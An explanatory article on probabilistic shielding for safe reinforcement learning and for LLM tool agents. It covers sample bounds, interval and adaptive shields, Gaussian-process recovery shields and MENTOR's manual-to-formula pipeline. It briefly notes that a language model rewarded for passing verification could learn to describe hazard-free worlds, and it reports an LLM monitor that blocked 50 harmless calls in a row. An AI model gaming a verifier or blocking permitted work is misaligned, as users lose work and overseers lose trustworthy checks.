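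This method depends on observations that repeat, which camera images almost never do. Approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli proposed in 2023, instead uses a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict how these numbers change. The shield then uses the network to simulate possible futures and estimates how often they end in an accident.

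This removes the need for a PRISM file and a finite list of states, but it also removes most of the guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields based on learned latent models generally have no guarantee for a finite number of samples. The network may predict wrongly, and the simulated futures may not include a rare accident.

### How many samples one probability takes

A statistical guarantee requires a margin of error for every probability in the model. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality. If an agent has tried an action N times in a state, the true probability of an outcome differs from its observed frequency by at most

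η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

with a confidence of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the user of the three-cell world wants a shield with a threshold of 0.15 to permit retreating. The true probability of falling is 0.1. If the observed frequency is also 0.1, the margin can be at most 0.05. For 95% confidence, this requires

N = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

retreats, about 74 of which end in the lava. A margin of 0.01 would require 18,445 retreats, because the number grows with the square of the precision.

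Hoeffding's inequality is simple but requires more data than necessary. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' 2026 method uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which takes the observed frequency into account. With this interval, about 210 retreats with 21 falls are enough to put the upper limit just below 0.15. The difference is greatest for rare events. If an action has never caused an accident, 368 attempts are enough to put the upper limit on its accident probability below 1%, compared with 18,445 under Hoeffding's inequality.

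These figures are for a single probability, but all of a shield's margins must hold at once. In a model with 5,000 combinations of state and action and two possible outcomes for each, the program has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among 10,000 probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 2,580 samples per combination for a margin of 0.05, or 12.9 million in total. An agent that explores freely will need many more steps, because it visits some states much less often than others.

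Sampling also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. The user can solve this by listing every possible transition, which leaves only the probabilities to be learned. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider a user who cannot do this but can state the smallest probability that any real transition has. If that minimum is 0.05 and an action has led to the same state 72 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that it has no other outcome. If the minimum is 0.001, the same confidence requires about 3,700 identical results.

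### Shields that use intervals

An interval MDP stores these limits instead of single probabilities. When the program calculates the risk of an action, it assumes the worst probabilities the intervals allow. After 210 retreats with 21 falls, the interval runs from about 0.06 to just under 0.15, so the shield treats the risk of retreating as almost 0.15. More data narrows the interval and makes the shield less strict.

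The 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires the user to know the safety-relevant dynamics. Their 2026 method instead requires a simulator that can sample every action in every state, which the ordinary Gymnasium interface does not allow. The simulator can cover only the safety abstraction. Because the accidents happen in simulation, a user with an accurate simulator avoids the circular problem of needing real accidents to learn how to prevent them.

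The resulting shield limits the total risk of a run, both during and after training, with a confidence level the user chooses. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose 95% and took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. One test, a Pac-Man maze, has a safety abstraction with 4,624 states. With four actions per state, taking 20,000 samples per pair would require about 370 million simulated steps.

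Their shields stayed within the risk limit at every sample size for which they could build one. With too few samples on a slippery version of the maze, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet even a lenient limit of 50%. Shields computed from single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The researchers ran only 15 test episodes per measurement and averaged over three random seeds, which is too few to distinguish a risk of 5% from one of 3%.

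Galesloot and colleagues use a fixed set of old records instead of a simulator. The user must know which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. If every state has at least one action whose risk in the real environment is within the threshold, then every action the shield permits is also within it, with a confidence of 90% in their experiments. The threshold applies to each decision separately, as in TempestPy.

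They combined the shield with algorithms that try to improve on the policy that produced the records, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In the largest environment, a maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one, whatever the size of the dataset. On a frozen lake, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

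Collecting the records still meant taking risks. The policy used to collect them acted at random half the time in the maze and 95% of the time in another test, with a boat above a waterfall. A hospital or factory may already have years of records, but these will contain little information about actions that its staff sensibly avoided.

### Updating the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent collects its own data, and the program recomputes the intervals and the shield after every 1,000 episodes. The user supplies the list of possible transitions but no probabilities.

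At first, almost every action looks unsafe because the intervals are so wide. The shield does not distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions with too little data, so an agent that always obeyed it might never learn that a blocked action was safe. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield in the 5% of steps when it explores at random. When they made it obey the shield in those steps too, it generally stopped exploring once it had one permitted route, and in two of the five environments it missed better routes.

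This gives up the guarantee during training. The default method for estimating intervals also has no statistical guarantee. An alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality has one, but it needs more data, and its estimates sometimes did not become precise enough.

The next table shows the final agents' average reward and probability of an accident per episode, over 100 runs. In the first environment, one aircraft has to avoid another. In the second, an ant has to get past a predator, and in the third, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. The threshold was 5% in all three.

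| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Ant | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9, 12.9% | −10.7, 9.7% | −2.3, 0% |
| 1,000 | 14.9, 8.3% | 5.3, 4.5% | 8.3, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.7, 7.0% | 6.1, 4.0% | 12.9, 8.2% |

Near the gravity well, agents without a shield crashed in 99.2% of episodes despite a penalty for crashing. A shield computed from the exact model reduced this to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.9. With the default of 1,000 episodes, the learned shield was about as safe, but the reward was less than half as high.

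The aircraft exceeded the 5% threshold at all three settings. The agent tends to find an imperfect route early and collect most of its data there. This narrows the route's intervals, so it looks safer than routes the agent has hardly tried. The shield then keeps the agent on that route, even if a safer one exists. Updating more often made this environment more dangerous.

### A safe controller and a learned model of motion

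These interval methods suit a machine that moves continuously only if someone divides its positions and speeds into a finite list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the motion directly, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The margin widens where the model has little data.

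The user supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the machine never leaves while this controller is in charge. For a pole balanced on a cart, the region might contain all positions in which the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly. The agent starts inside the region but may leave it. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the agent's proposed action would lead to.
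2. It predicts the states that would follow if the backup controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability.
3. It permits the action if all the predicted regions are within the safety limits and the last one is entirely inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

The agent can therefore go anywhere from which the backup controller could still bring it back. If each permitted step has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making recovery fail, the chance of a failure over 1,000 steps is at most 10%. This bound holds only once the learned model's margins are accurate, and Goodall reports some violations early in training, before the margins were accurate.

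The table compares the method's results at the end of training with those of two others, averaged over five runs. DMPS is a shielding method that uses the exact dynamics, and CPO is a learning algorithm designed to keep a cost below a limit without a model. Each entry gives the reward and the share of safe runs.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a hill | 91.3, 100% | 81.2, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% |
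| Steering past an obstacle | 22.9, 100% | 20.2, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% |
| Balancing a pole at a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 65.1, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% |

In the first two tasks, the shield with the learned model did no worse than DMPS, which had exact knowledge and ran without disturbances or sensor noise. In the pole task, both shields earned much less reward than CPO.

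The hopping robot's perfect score is misleading because the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot earns one point per step for staying upright and extra points for moving forward. The backup controller held it upright for all 1,000 steps, and the agent's policy never had any effect. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small region in which it works, and considers finding larger regions for such robots an open problem.

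Someone also has to supply the backup controller. For the hopping robot, the researchers derived it from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics around a standing position. They therefore needed to know the equations of motion approximately before the agent could start, even though the agent itself did not need to know them.

### Language models as authors of PRISM files

A language model can draft a model of the environment from documentation, source code or a few observations before the agent has taken a step. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) is a research agenda, with no experiments, that proposes making this part of how an agent works.

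In one of its examples, a robot delivers packages in a warehouse and finds a corridor blocked. A language model revises the robot's task and writes a new PRISM program for the changed warehouse. A model checker such as Storm tests whether the program satisfies the requirements. If it doesn't, the model checker returns a counterexample, which the language model uses to revise the program. The robot then acts on the result and collects new observations, and the process repeats.

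The model checker in this loop checks the program against the requirement, not against the real warehouse. If the language model leaves out the forklifts that use a certain aisle, the program passes more easily. Delgrange also suggests training the language model with successful verification as a reward. This could teach it to describe worlds in which nothing goes wrong, unless the reward also depends on how well the program predicts real observations.

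Delgrange wants agents to measure how far their model differs from the real environment and to treat rarely visited routes as uncertified until they have enough data. That would again require the sample sizes calculated above. Delgrange also acknowledges that generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors may grow from one revision to the next.

### Turning a written procedure into a shield

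Anand and colleagues built and tested MENTOR, a system that generates the safety requirement from a manual written for human employees. It shields language-model agents that carry out office tasks with software tools and do not learn by trial and error.

MENTOR's example is a manual for booking business trips. It requires employees to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. The first rule becomes a temporal-logic formula such as `!(train | flight) W distance_checked`. `W` ("weak until") forbids bookings until someone has checked the distance but, unlike `U`, doesn't require the check ever to happen. The business-class rule depends on a booking's details, so MENTOR expresses it as a condition for Z3, a program that checks whether values such as a travel class satisfy a set of constraints.

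MENTOR turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, then uses the game to compute which tool calls to block and which would bring the task closer to completion. For example, if the agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, the shield blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.

Three instances of a language model produce and check the translation. The translator writes the formulas and constraints. The evaluator separately reads the manual, generates sequences of tool calls and labels each as allowed or forbidden. An ordinary program then applies the formulas to these sequences and reports every disagreement with the labels. The translator can correct its formulas or challenge the label, in which case the third instance, the orchestrator, checks the manual and decides which is right. The process ends when no disagreements remain or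 after a fixed number of rounds.

Anand and colleagues say that passing this test is some evidence, but not proof, that the formulas match the manual. The test can find a formula that contradicts the evaluator's reading, but not a misreading that the translator and evaluator share. A shared misreading is a real possibility because Claude Opus 5 did the whole translation in the experiments. The test also misses a mistranslated rule if the evaluator writes no example that exposes the error.

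A task counted as successful only if the agent followed the manual in all five attempts. MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 62% to 77% on one set of software-operations tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. The largest gain was on a set of healthcare tasks, where Llama 3.1, a small open model, went from 0% to 85%.

These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how many formulas were correct. A failure may come from the translation, from an agent that ignores advice, or from the separate language model that serves as the translation function, turning free text into events the shield can process. Most untrained open models did this last job badly. When Anand and colleagues used weaker models to write the formulas, compliance dropped.

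Mistakes are easier to correct in a formal translation than in a language model that judges each action as it comes up. One of the systems compared with MENTOR uses a language model this way. In one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because it wrongly treated each one as needing the customer's confirmation. A formula can contain the same mistake, but a person can find it once and correct it for every later task.

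MENTOR avoids the hardest part of building a shield for a robot, which is modeling physical behavior such as how a walking robot falls. Its rules concern the order of tool calls, their arguments and their reported results, and the software already lists the available tools. The game can let the environment return any result, so there is no need to model how an airline works, for example.

### What remains when the code is cheap

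Much of the work that discourages people from using shields is ordinary programming that coding agents do well, such as compiling Tempest, parsing its tables, matching action numbers and passing masks to PPO. PRISM is a small, publicly documented language, so agents may be able to write models in it for users who haven't learned it. If the main obstacle is the need for the expertise that Pranger and Könighofer describe, coding agents may do more to remove it than any library.

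This argument is convincing for code that is easy to test. For a small model, one test can go through every state and compare the action mask with the calculated risks. Another can run a simulator thousands of times and compare the frequencies with the probabilities in the PRISM file. A coding agent can write both tests. If it can read the simulator's source code, it may also find outcomes that sampling would miss, because a branch that runs once in a million steps is as easy to see in the code as any other.

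But these tests compare the model with a simulator, and a robot may behave differently from its simulator. The safety requirement may have no reference to test against, since only the user can say what counts as an accident and how much risk is acceptable. Even professionals who write such checks overlook things. Anand and colleagues found that the official evaluator of SOP-Bench, a benchmark for office agents, accepted some incorrect results because it did not check the arguments of tool calls.

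Reviewing a formula is still easier than writing one. In Greenman and colleagues' study, students made about half as many mistakes reading formulas as writing them. If a language model drafted the formula and explained it in plain English, with examples of what it allows and forbids, the user would only have to review it. But people might approve a plausible draft too readily, as participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to do with faulty rules.

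Language models and interval methods could also be combined. The adaptive shield and the one computed from old records both need a list of possible transitions, whose probabilities they learn from data. A language model could draft that list, and a reviewer would only have to check whether anything else could happen in each situation. A warehouse manager could do this without knowing PRISM. The check would have to be right, though, because the intervals cover only the outcomes on the list. If the list left out a forklift, more data about the listed outcomes would not correct the omission.
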